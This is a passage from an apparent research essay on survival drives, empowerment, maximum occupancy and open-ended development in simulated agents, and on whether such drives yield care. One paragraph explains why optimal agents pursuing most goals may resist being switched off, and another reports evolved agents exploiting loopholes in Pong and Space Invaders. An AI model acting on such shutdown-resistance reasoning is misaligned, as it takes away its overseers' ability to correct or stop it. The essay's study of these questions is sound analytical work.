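*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) directly compares all three drives. The agents moved around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. Each agent could store 30 units of energy, and a meal restored 15. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the two sources when it had more than about 15 units, and headed for food when it had less.

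The active inference agents that lived longest used the fewest of their options. A setting controlled how strictly each agent followed its best option. At the loosest setting tested, agents lived for an average of 539 steps and typically visited 22 or 23 of the 25 cells. At the strictest, they lived for 4,883 steps, typically visited six cells, and spent 99.8% of their time at one food source.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also compared agents with similar lifespans. The maximum occupancy agent's behavior was more varied. It made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps and spent 26% of its time on food, while the active inference agent made 3.8 trips and spent 41% of its time on food. But this active inference agent was one of the looser ones, so a designer who cared only about survival would still choose the strictest active inference agent.

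The comparison also depended on the penalty for dying in the active inference model, which the modellers had to pick. With a penalty of zero, all but the stricter agents ranked near-starvation above a full store of energy. A penalty of 1,382, the value consistent with the model's other settings, made agents live far longer but move very little. The main results used 100, which gave a mixture of survival and exploration. The maximum occupancy agent needs no separate penalty for death, but its designer still determines how much it stands to lose by choosing γ. With five actions, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the maximum value of a future from about 161 to about 1,609.

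The empowerment agent behaved much like the active inference agent in this grid and settled around one food source. It looked only five steps ahead, and the other source was eight moves away. Five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions, and ten would allow nearly ten million. This growth is the main reason most experiments with empowerment have used small worlds.

### Empowerment in a larger world

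In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid listing every sequence by training two policies. The first learns a set of skills that lead to different outcomes, and a classifier predicts from the outcome which skill the agent used. The easier the skills are to tell apart, the more control the agent has from its starting point. The second policy earns reward for reaching places from which many distinguishable skills are available.

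The researchers tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, the survival world in which homeostatic agents learned to forage and build shelters. After a billion steps of training, the agents regularly unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements in a run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration methods that used no task reward. They collected materials, made tools and learned to dodge or kill enemies. One agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables as a kind of house. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting.

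This is the best evidence so far that a drive for options can produce survival skills as a by-product in a complicated world. However, Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over the contents of the agent's inventory and deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst. Had they included health, an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to lower it, since that is also a form of control. Empowerment is a strange foundation for self-maintenance if injuring oneself counts as much as healing oneself. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing what the agent should control.

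That choice can change an agent's whole behaviour. In another test, a simulated robot shared an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables for the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball. Nobody rewarded either behaviour directly, so both arose without explicit reward design in the task-free sense. But the designer could choose between them by changing which variables empowerment covered.

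### A safe shelter and a dangerous field

Even with a perfect measure of empowerment, maximizing survival and maximizing options can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent has to settle in either a one-cell shelter or a field where it can reach 13 cells. The risk of death per step is 0.1% in the shelter and 1% in the field, so the agent's chance of surviving 100 steps is about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) in the shelter and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) in the field.

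Two-step empowerment is higher in the field than in the shelter. In the shelter, everything the agent does has the same result, so its empowerment is zero. In the field it is 3.70 bits, or about 3.63 if we treat death as an outcome that occurs regardless of the agent's actions. Even with a 50% risk of death at each step, it would be about 0.93 bits, so an agent maximising empowerment would still choose the field.

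The safe shelter is a problem for the inference from survival to options. Christov-Moore and colleagues reason that higher empowerment should generally go with a better chance of avoiding terminal states, because those states have zero empowerment. Zero is the lowest possible score, but the safe shelter has it too, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of death. The original rule was to keep options open when everything else is equal, and in this example the risks are not equal.

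Under the maximum occupancy principle, the agent's choice between the shelter and the field can depend on a seemingly trivial modelling detail, namely whether trying to walk into a wall counts as an action. If it doesn't, the agent has only one action in the shelter, so its future there is worth nothing and it should choose the field. If it does, the agent has five actions in both places. With γ at 0.99 and β at 0, the shelter is then worth about 146 and the field about 81, because the agent can expect to live longer in the shelter. In the grid that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used, an agent could choose a blocked move and stay where it was, while Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their agents the full set of moves only away from walls.

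The best reply is that two steps are too few to measure empowerment over. Suppose the danger is a storm that lasts 100 steps, after which the risk disappears and the shelter opens onto the same 13 cells. Measured over 102 steps, the empowerment of an agent that waits in the shelter is about 3.35 bits, because it has a 90% chance of surviving to use those cells. For an agent that stays in the field, it is about 1.35 bits. Over this longer horizon, both empowerment and the chance of survival are higher in the shelter.

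But the longer horizon helps only because the shelter opens. If neither place ever changes, the shelter's empowerment stays at zero however far ahead the agent looks, even though the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37% there and less than one in 20,000 in the field.

Change can also make the field safer than the shelter. The shelter might flood and drown an agent with nowhere else to go. The possibility of such changes is the strongest reason for a mortal agent to value options it doesn't currently need, but its force depends on how likely they are. If a flood would kill an agent in the shelter and leave one in the field unharmed, the chance of a flood within 100 steps would have to exceed about 60% before the field became the safer choice. So the need to survive gives an agent reason to keep its options open when threats are varied and hard to predict and doing so has little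 downside, but not when the agent knows of a safe place and the alternatives are dangerous.

### Why many goals favour options

The link has some mathematical support when future needs are uncertain. Ji and colleagues prove that, in a world with finitely many states, empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later. They assume that each state's reward is random and that no state is more likely than another to be good. When the agent picks the skill that best suits the reward, its expected reward is at least roughly half the information its skills carry about future states, measured in nats.

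The result is only a lower bound, so a state with more empowerment can still be worse for adapting. In one example, a state leads reliably to either of two places, while another leads less reliably to any of three. The first has higher empowerment, but the second allows better adaptation. The guarantee also fails in continuous worlds, where an agent may have a huge number of distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same reward, and when rewards are concentrated in particular states. Staying alive is a goal of the concentrated kind, since food and safety matter far more than most other differences between states.

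Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a related theorem about optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible. As Ji and colleagues describe it, if the environment has certain symmetries and the reward function is uncertain, optimal agents prefer actions that leave many future options.

A version of the shelter without any risk of death shows why. Suppose an agent must choose once between a single cell and a field of 13 cells, and can then stay forever in any cell it can reach. If we assign rewards to the 14 cells at random, the best cell is in the field 13 times out of 14, so a far-sighted agent should choose the field about 93% of the time. For every set of rewards that makes the single cell best, swapping that cell's reward with that of each field cell in turn gives 13 sets that make the field best. Most sets of rewards therefore favor the choice that keeps more options open, even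 though none of them rewards having options.

This supports the link in a way that experiments on empowerment cannot, because in those experiments someone wrote the drive for options into the objective. The theorem suggests that a designer may not need to, because an agent that pursues some other goal well will often keep its options open anyway. The theorem is about most goals, but any particular goal can be an exception, as survival is in the dangerous field. It also concerns optimal policies, which training may not produce.

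This generality is also worrying, because the result holds for goals nobody would want an agent to have as well as for good ones. Being switched off resembles the single cell because it leaves one possible outcome instead of many, so for most goals a far-sighted agent does better by preventing it. An agent may therefore resist being switched off even if it has no drive for self-preservation.

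## Whether agents that only have to survive keep developing

An agent can keep many options open and still use only the same few throughout its life. Its development is open-ended only if new behaviour keeps appearing after it has learned to stay alive. To test whether the need to survive is enough to produce this, we first need a way to tell continued development from mere change.

### Novel and learnable

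Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition precise enough to test. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of outputs, such as designs, behaviours or whole agents, and keeps trying to predict the next ones. Let loss(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The series is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later output T′ for which

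expected loss(t, T′) > expected loss(t, T)

The series is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

expected loss(t′, T) < expected loss(t, T)

In other words, whenever an observer stops learning, some later outputs will be harder to predict, but an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting each of them. A good mathematics course has both properties until it ends. After three lessons a student can hardly guess what lesson 30 contains, but after 29 the student can guess much better.

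Endless repetition and endless noise both fail the novelty test, because neither gets harder to predict over time. If a machine prints the same twelve pages over and over, an observer who has noticed the pattern can predict every later page perfectly. For a fair die, the best prediction gives each face a one-in-six chance. That leaves log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of surprise per roll, and the millionth roll is no harder to predict than the next one.

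Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to random, unrelated channels. It may surprise the viewer forever, but it fails the learnability test because the channels already seen don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in it. It also depends on what the observer tries to predict. In a simulated population, someone predicting every agent's exact position might see mostly noise, while someone predicting the agents' strategies might see the same strategy repeated for a million steps. Because no experiment runs forever, Hughes and colleagues describe systems as open-ended up to some time horizon.

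An experimenter could apply the definition by recording a population's behaviour at intervals and training a predictor on the early records. If development continued, the predictor's error would keep rising on later records, but training it on the records in between as well would reduce that error.

### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

The main reason to expect open-ended development from survival alone is that it has happened once. Evolution on Earth had no task to complete, yet it produced photosynthesis, bodies with many cells, and brains. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that evolution also deals with uncertainty that cannot be measured, which reinforcement learning mostly ignores. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921. The chance of rolling a six is a risk.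 The invention of the wheel was uncertain in Knight's sense, because anyone able to work out its probability beforehand would already have had the idea of a wheel.

An agent trained on a fixed objective prepares only for risks that its designers thought to include, because even when they vary the training environment, they choose the variations. The usual objective also gives distant consequences almost no weight. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts about 0.00004 times as much as one happening now. Dividing training into separate episodes also hides slow damage. A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly faster loses almost nothing within one episode, but the wear accumulates over its life.

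Training harder can make this worse, because the agent learns to depend on whatever stayed constant during training. Similarly, an aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly more efficient on a normal flight but much more dangerous when something goes wrong.

Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to a combination of four things. Lineages face a test of survival with no end date. Populations keep producing variants, each in effect a bet about the future. The adaptations of one species create new problems for others. Evolution can also change any part of an organism, including how it learns. Their favourite example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and outcompeted native species there.

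The mussel example is biased toward success, because species that die on arrival go unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years before better-adapted predators helped drive them to extinction. A long record of survival is some evidence that a way of life can cope with surprises, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

Much of this robustness belongs to populations, which is a more serious limitation for the argument about embodied agents. Members of a population differ, so when something unforeseen happens, selection can remove those that fail while others survive. A single mortal agent lacks that variety, and giving it a body that can break makes failure possible without providing the means by which a population recovers.

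A lineage can also be robust without producing much novelty. The coelacanth, for example, is a fish whose lineage has kept much the same body plan for 400 million years. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats adaptation as two processes, one that improves solutions to a known problem and another that searches for novelty and can create new niches and objectives. If that is right, pressure to survive produces open-endedness only when something also keeps generating variety.

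### Three worlds without a task reward

Several simulations have tried to recreate these conditions with agents that receive no reward. The smallest is in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021). *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a richer one, and *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes by far the largest. In all three, each agent is controlled by a neural network that does not change during the agent's lifetime. Offspring receive a copy of their parent's network, usually with small random changes.

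| Study | Population | What agents need to survive | What agents need to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and Hays | Up to 32 | Avoid a losing state in a game or control task; in some tests, also earn energy | A random chance at each step, and an empty cell |
| Lu and colleagues | 32 to 256 | Eat enough to pay for their actions and for ageing | A minimum store of energy |
| Bejjani and colleagues | 128 to 32,768 at the start; over 60,000 in the largest runs | Collect energy and water, and avoid being killed | Enough spare biomass to make a body for the child |

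In Schmidgall and Hays's simplest test, development stopped once the organisms could survive. Each organism only had to balance a pole on a cart, and it died if the pole fell too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole. Its descendants filled the grid, and deaths stopped. Because a birth required an empty cell, births must have stopped too, and so must evolution.

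The same thing happened in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. An organism died if it let the ball past. The population found a position where the computer opponent always returned the ball to the same spot, so the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien would have ended the game and the organism's life, so organisms killed every alien except one and then dodged its shots. An organism that has found one of these clever solutions has no reason to look for another. Schmidgall and Hays did not test whether a larger grid would change this.

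Bejjani and colleagues' agents faced a harder problem, partly because they changed their environment. In one terrain, a beach, agents needed water, which came from the sea, and biomass, the material for making offspring. Some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died, leaving their biomass there. After 50,000 steps, this had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land, and the sea no longer held enough biomass to support a large population. In a typical run where agents had no sense of direction, the last one died around step 185,000.

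When agents had a compass, some evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. In a typical run, mining began around step 150,000, and by step 200,000 the miners had cleared the beach. The population then remained largely stable until the run ended at two million steps, so the main innovation happened in the first tenth of the run.

Mining appeared much more reliably on larger maps. When agents had a compass, it appeared in all 12 runs on the three largest beach maps, but in only three of four runs on a 128-by-128 map and two of four on a 64-by-64 map. No populations died out on the three largest maps, while one of four died out on the 128-by-128 map and three of four on the 64-by-64 map.

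Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world differs from many small worlds with the same total area. All four runs on 512-by-512 maps produced mining and had no extinctions, while mining was unreliable and extinction common across 64 runs on 128-by-128 maps. They attribute the difference to a large population trying more mutations and to a successful variant taking longer to spread across a large map, which preserves diversity.

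This is good evidence that scale helps populations find and keep a behaviour, but weaker evidence for open-endedness. In the largest beach world, biomass later built up again at the ends of the beach and some groups started mining there, but this repeated an existing solution in a new place. In a separate ocean world, agents that could see foraged more efficiently and attacked less often than blind ones, killing about three agents for every four attacks. These agents had different senses from the miners and lived in a different terrain, so their predation wasn't a later stage in the miners' development.

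In JaxLife, agents could alter the land and program robots by sending them messages. Each run lasted 65,536 steps. In one run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed a diagonal band, which Lu and colleagues call a bridge, and travelled along it. The robots helped make the ground produce more food, so the agents had developed something like farming. Energy use rose sharply. Later the bridge collapsed, energy use fell, and the agents lost this farming.

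In JaxLife, larger populations did not reliably develop more. Very small populations produced no meaningful large-scale patterns, but the population of 256 went through booms and crashes as it exhausted its main source of food. Agents in smaller populations gradually became more sensitive to each other's messages, while in the largest population this sensitivity stayed near zero. Lu and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions, so a few runs cannot show how development depends on population size.

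None of the three studies measured whether an observer would keep finding the agents' behaviour novel and learnable. The case that development levelled off therefore rests on their descriptions of behaviour, and a finer measure might detect changes they missed. Older work is somewhat encouraging. According to Lu and colleagues, Geb, which Alastair Channon described in 2006, was the first simulation reported to pass a statistical test of long-term evolutionary activity. But Lu and colleagues consider Geb and similar worlds relatively simple, and a world can keep producing adaptations without producing anything like new technology or care.

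### Where the design went

Removing the reward from a simulation leaves many other decisions to the designer. For example, Schmidgall and Hays wanted organisms that played Pong to win rather than rally endlessly, so they added a rule that an organism would starve unless it scored points at regular intervals. In another test, a simulated cheetah gained energy by moving forward, and its descendants evolved to run. There was no reward function, but making organisms run or starve imposes the designer's goal almost as directly as a reward for running would.

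A simulated arm had to touch a target to obtain energy. It evolved to spin rapidly while extending and folding, sweeping across every possible target instead of aiming. When the researchers made movement use up energy, the arm returned to slow, precise reaching. They were adjusting the conditions of survival much as other designers adjust a reward that has produced unwanted behaviour.

Bejjani and colleagues' rules were less direct. None mentioned mining, but it still depended heavily on what the designers provided. Mining appeared in 17 of 20 beach runs with a compass and only one of 20 without. It also required a suitable mutation rate, since populations died out when mutations were very small or very large. The starting amount of biomass affected both mining and extinction. In the ocean world, an attack originally killed in one blow, and agents attacked less after the designers halved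 the damage.

The list of possible actions sets an even firmer limit. Bejjani and colleagues' agents could rest, move, eat, attack and reproduce. A newborn received a fixed share of resources from its parent, but agents had no other direct way to give each other food. That makes the simulation a poor place to look for care, however long it runs.

People can set fixed rules without anticipating what agents will do under them. The rules of Go are short and list no strategies. Yet Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, as open-ended for human observers, because during training it kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. The laws of chemistry are also fixed, but that doesn't prove that evolution's products were designed.

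This reply is right that a designer can write the rules without writing the behaviour, but it is more useful to ask how much the designer had to foresee. The cheetah's designers had to decide that running should keep it alive. Mining was less predictable, because the agents created much of the opportunity for it when earlier generations died inland. Mining is therefore a better example of behaviour without explicit reward design, even though the designers supplied the beach and the compass.

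But the reply doesn't establish that a rich world will keep producing new behaviour. Lu and colleagues proved that JaxLife's robots could carry out any computation on an unlimited map. They also programmed robots by hand to patrol, carry agents and pass information across the map. The world therefore allowed far more than the farming that evolved in it. Selection can reach a complex behaviour only if the steps along the way also survive, and a rich set of possibilities doesn't ensure that.

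Hughes and colleagues summarise four conditions that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution. Individuals must meet some minimum standard before they can reproduce. Evolution must create new ways of meeting that standard. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world. The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

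Having to survive sets only a minimum standard. In the pole-balancing world, organisms created no new ways to live, because each had its own pole and they competed only for space. On the beach, deaths inland created a new way to live, but the population then settled into it. The last condition is also hard to meet when every agent has the same body and a network of fixed design, because such an agent cannot evolve a new sense or limb, whatever opportunities its neighbours create.

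Some systems partly avoid this problem by changing the environment as well. POET evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them and sometimes moves an agent to a different course. Skills learned on one course helped agents cross others that they could not learn to cross through direct training. Even so, Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can cross every terrain that can be described in the format its designers chose.

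### Coping with change and producing it

Generalisation, the more modest goal in Christov-Moore and colleagues' revised title, also differs in kind from open-endedness. An experimenter can test at a single moment how well an agent generalises, but testing for open-endedness requires a record of behaviour over time, because open-endedness is a property of a process. An agent that adjusts to a damaged motor and then does the same things as before has generalised, but an observer who already knew its behaviour would learn little more from watching it.

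AlphaGo is open-ended but not general, since it plays only Go. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that the large AI models of the time were general but not open-ended. The models had learned from fixed collections of data, so an observer who could model the same data would eventually find nothing new in their output. Hughes and colleagues allowed that regular retraining, or combining a model with an outside check on its ideas, could change this.

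AdA, a learning agent that Hughes and colleagues also discuss, illustrates the difference within a single system. It trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated three-dimensional world, and could solve a growing range of tasks excluded from its training. Novelty began to level off after about a month, although AdA could still generalise. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network.

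Even research on open-endedness often tests something closer to generalisation. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) points out that most such work assumes a series of fixed environments that don't differ dramatically. Researchers might expect an agent to cope with a variation on a familiar game, but not to learn Go and then play backgammon.

Generalisation can also be the wrong response to something new. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness. If it generalises when it finds an unfamiliar species that resembles the edible ones, it will eat the mushroom, but the sensible choice is to leave it alone. An agent that can die has good reason to learn this caution, which would help it survive in a changing world but would also keep it from finding out whether the new mushroom was food. A population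 can take that risk, because if one member eats the mushroom and dies, the others can carry on.

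## Helping others because it protects one's own options

Other agents can warn an agent of danger, bring it food or open the way to places it cannot reach alone. The first route to care proposed by Christov-Moore and colleagues starts from an agent's dependence on such help. Other agents widen or narrow the range of futures an agent can reach, so an agent that tries to keep its options open has to predict what they will do. If it looks far enough ahead, it should also preserve the agents it depends on.

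In one example, a robot recharges a partner that opens doors for it. When the door is closed, the robot is at a dead end and can reach only three cells in two steps, compared with 13 when the door is open. The open door adds about 2.1 bits to the robot's empowerment (3.70 − 1.58), which the robot loses if the partner's battery runs out. A robot that maximises only its own empowerment therefore has a reason to recharge its partner, even though nobody has rewarded it for helping.

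Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent with experience of irreversible changes should become cautious about drastic actions, such as letting a partner die. Suppose a partner is useless today but has a 10% chance of being worth 50 points later. Its expected value is 5 points, so the agent should give up as many as 5 points to keep it alive. But the same reasoning applies to threats. If a neighbour has a 10% chance of taking 50 points from the agent later, the agent has a reason to kill it now, and killing is more attractive because death is permanent.

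### When helping pays

Help of this kind is instrumental care, and a self-interested agent gains by it only when

probability of a return × size of the return > cost of helping

The cost and the return are in whatever units the agent's objective uses, such as energy or bits.

| Situation | Probability of return | Return | Expected return | Cost | Does helping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable partner | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
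| Undependable partner | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Helper has become self-sufficient | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | No |

In the last case, the helper stops helping because it has learned to open most doors itself, even though the partner is as dependable as before and needs help just as much.

The argument also needs far-sighted agents, because the return from helping is worth less the later it arrives. If the agent discounts later rewards with γ at 0.99, an expected return of 3 outweighs the loss of 2 only if it arrives within about 40 steps. With γ at 0.999, the limit is about 405 steps.

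The probability in the condition should also be the amount by which helping raises the chance that the partner returns the favour. If the partner would return it with probability 0.6 when helped and 0.3 when ignored, helping adds only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than what the helper gives up. This is a serious problem in groups. When ten robots depend on one door-opener, each does best if another robot recharges the door-opener, so all ten can let it run down even though they all need it.

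The condition also undermines the idea that a dying agent will help those who outlast it. Any return on that help would come after the agent's death, when its rewards have stopped, so the expected return is zero. The agent would help only if its objective counted what happens after it dies, and someone or something would have to add that to the objective.

Sick and injured agents fare badly for a similar reason. They often take more effort to help and are less likely to return the help, so instrumental care tends to fail when agents need it most.

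### Partners as part of the self

Christov-Moore and colleagues also claim that reliable partners can become part of an agent's model of itself, which might make care less conditional. An agent whose body can change has to track how well its parts work. A partner that dependably does what the agent intends might enter its self-model just as a tool does. The agent would then look after the partner as part of looking after itself.

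The proposal draws support from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people respond to others' gestures and vulnerabilities through their own bodies before they reason about them. This may describe people well, but they have evolved nervous systems and were usually raised by carers, so it doesn't follow that depending on a partner is enough to produce the same response in an artificial agent.

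To distinguish an expanded self from ordinary dependence, an experimenter needs cases where the two predict different behaviour. One test is to prop the doors open. Another is to threaten the partner with a harm that would leave it just as useful. If the partner opens doors with its left arm and is about to lose its right one, a robot that merely depends on the partner should make no effort to save the right arm. A third test is to offer a new partner that opens doors equally well and needs less power. The dependent robot should switch and let the old partner run down.

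Even if the agent's self-model did include a partner, the partner would not necessarily be safe. Many lizards shed their tails to escape predators. An agent that treats its partner as part of its own body may likewise sacrifice it.

Reliability is also a poor basis for care because injury makes a partner less reliable. If partners belong to the self-model only as long as they respond dependably, an injured partner drops out of it just when it needs help. An animal's own injured leg stays in its self-model, partly because it hurts. A partner's injury would have the same effect only if it raised the agent's own homeostatic drive. This homeostatic coupling is a separate route to care and does not follow from dependence.

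### What happens when agents pursue only their own empowerment

If dependence leads to care, we might expect care to appear among agents that seek only their own empowerment and can affect one another. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in two simulations.

They treat the agents as communication channels that interfere with each other, like several people talking in the same room. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own future sensors, and everyone else's actions are noise. For an agent that controls a single quantity, such as an angle, this gives

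empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + own signal / (sensor noise + interference))

where the signal and both kinds of noise are variances. If an agent's own signal is 15 and its sensor noise is 1, it has 2 bits of empowerment. Interference of 4 from a neighbour reduces this to 1 bit.

Each agent has a limited budget of action strength. To calculate empowerment, the method spreads one agent's budget over the directions in which its actions have the most effect, given the interference from the other agents. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent could gain by changing only its own allocation. In game theory, this state is called a Nash equilibrium.

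The formula makes it harder to explain how empowerment could lead to care. A neighbour with more freedom to act interferes more, which directly reduces the agent's own control. The neighbour can still be useful by putting the agent in a better position, but this gives the agent a reason to value the neighbour's usefulness and predictability, not its freedom.

#### Two pendulums

In the smaller simulation, two pendulums each had a motor at the hinge, and an elastic tendon joined their tips. Each agent sensed only its own angle. Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque, or turning force, of each motor and counted a pendulum as upright if it was within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

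When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the two had similar strength, both could get upright together. Below a torque of about 0.5, neither got upright.

Neither agent had to value the other's success for them to cooperate. Their cooperation also wasn't care, because neither gave anything up for the other. Each agent generally had less empowerment when both agents' empowerment rose together than a strong agent had when it dominated a weak one. An agent able to dominate therefore had a reason to do so, and the other agent's strength prevented this in the cooperative cases.

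Shah and colleagues then changed the right agent's objective so that it maximised the left agent's empowerment instead of its own, while the left agent still maximised its own. The left pendulum reached the upright position over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it had been too weak under the original objectives. The more torque the right agent had, the less the left agent needed to get upright. The right agent sustains another's ability to act and gives up pursuing its own control, but it does so because the researchers chose whose empowerment it maximises, which is explicit reward design.

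#### A flock

The larger simulation had 125 agents moving at constant speed in a two-dimensional world. Each agent tended to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours, as in simple models of flocking, but it could also control its own turning. Without that control, the whole flock soon moved in the same direction and the agents' average empowerment fell, because each agent had less and less influence over where it was heading.

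When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock instead split into two bands moving in opposite directions. Each agent kept more control over its own direction, and average empowerment stayed much higher than in the ordinary flock. The agents had organised themselves without instructions, but no agent helped another.

In a separate run with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader, and the leader's empowerment rose. The others lined up with each other while the leader travelled against them, so they gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. As with the pendulums, the researchers had chosen both the aim and the beneficiary.

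Whether a drive for options brings agents together can also depend on the sensors a designer gives them. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which each agent tried to maximise the number of different views it could reach. Those agents stayed together, moved in the same direction and avoided collisions. The two objectives are closely related, but Charlesworth and Turner's agents saw their neighbours, while each agent in Shah and colleagues' flock sensed only its own heading.

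Dependence in the flock was also very local. Agents within 1.76 units of each other had about 730 times as much direct influence on one another as agents 1.76 to 3.52 units apart. Effects could still travel through chains of neighbours, but an agent that helped others in proportion to their direct influence on it would have almost no reason to help any that weren't nearby.

These simulations are a limited test of the argument from dependence. The agents could not break or die, so a dominant pendulum lost nothing by holding its partner down. Each agent also chose its next action as if the others would do nothing, and the pendulums looked only 1.3 seconds ahead. Agents that remembered how others had treated them, and could withhold help later, might behave better. The results do show that being physically tied to another agent and seeking control over one's own future are not enough to produce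 care.

### The pet behind the fence

An experiment with the maximum occupancy principle looks like better evidence, because the agent helped another that did nothing for it in return. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed an agent and a pet in a small world divided by a fence. The agent could walk anywhere, and could open or close the fence by going to a lever in one corner. The pet moved at random, and a closed fence confined it to whichever side it was on.

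When β, the weight on unpredictable states, was 0, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it started. As β rose, the agent left the fence open for longer. With β at 1, the fence was nearly always open, and the pet could roam.

The agent left the fence open, although it could have made its own behaviour more varied by continuing to use the lever. It gave up some of its own freedom and the pet gained some, so the behaviour counts as care. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite it as an early form of altruism that appears once the agent's representation of the world includes the other's states, even though the objective contains no explicit concern for others.

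The objective does not support that description. The pet's location was part of the agent's state, so the pet's random movements made the next state less predictable, and the agent earned reward for this in proportion to β. Suppose a closed fence blocks three of the pet's nine possible moves. The entropy of the pet's next position is then ln 6, about 1.79, compared with ln 9, about 2.20, when the fence is open. At β = 1 the agent therefore earns about 0.41 more on that step if the fence is open. At β = 0 it earns nothing extra, although its state still includes the pet's location. Including the pet in the state was therefore not enough to produce the help, because the agent also had to earn reward for the pet's movements.

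Freeing the pet was not part of the objective, so the result is a fair example of care without explicit reward design in the task-free sense. But it fails the stricter self-regarding test because the objective included the pet's movements.

The agent also valued the pet's unpredictability, which is different from its welfare. It would have opened the fence just as readily for a ball that rolled about at random. If the pet had always walked straight to its bed, freeing it would have added nothing to the agent's objective, because its movements would have been predictable. If there had been danger on the other side, the agent would have had a reason to keep the pet in only if being hurt made its later movements less varied. Death would do that, so an agent with this objective might protect a mortal pet from being killed, which is a point in the principle's favour, but it would have less reason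 to protect the pet from pain.

### Growing up together

Another possible source of attachment is early experience. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) simulated agents with bodies modelled on newborn birds and a camera on the head. Each agent learned to predict what it would see next and was rewarded when its prediction was wrong, with a small penalty for moving. It received no reward for being near others.

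In one experiment, ten agents grew up together in a fenced field with grass, trees and mountains, while another ten grew up without groupmates. The researchers then stopped all learning and watched each set of ten agents together. They measured the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour, divided by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. A value near 1 means no grouping, and lower values mean the agents stay closer together. The agents that grew up together scored 0.40, and those without groupmates scored 1.19.

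Lee and colleagues expected this because groupmates were the least predictable things in the field. They also varied the strength of the curiosity reward. The agents grouped at strengths of 0.1 and 1.0, but at 0.01 they were no closer together than agents moving at random.

This is good evidence that agents can become attracted to company without a social reward, but grouping together is different from helping. The agents had no needs that a neighbour could meet, could not be injured and gave up nothing for one another. Being close to others may give an agent more chances to help, but it also creates more chances to compete or steal.

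The attraction also extended to objects. In another experiment, each agent grew up alone with an object that moved at random. Afterwards it spent more time near that object than near one of a different colour or shape, much as a young bird follows whatever it saw first.

Lee and colleagues explain that the agents kept their preference for the familiar object only because they stopped learning. Otherwise, they would have gone on looking for unpredictable experiences. The attachment formed because it was rewarding, but it lasted after the reward ended because the agents could no longer change. This suggests a way for instrumental care to become non-instrumental. If an agent learned to help its companions while it benefited from helping, and then lost the ability to unlearn this, it would keep helping after the benefits ended. Many animals form lasting attachments during short periods early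 in life. In the simulation, though, the researchers decided when learning stopped, and the same inability to unlearn would also preserve harmful attachments.

### Helping one person at another's expense

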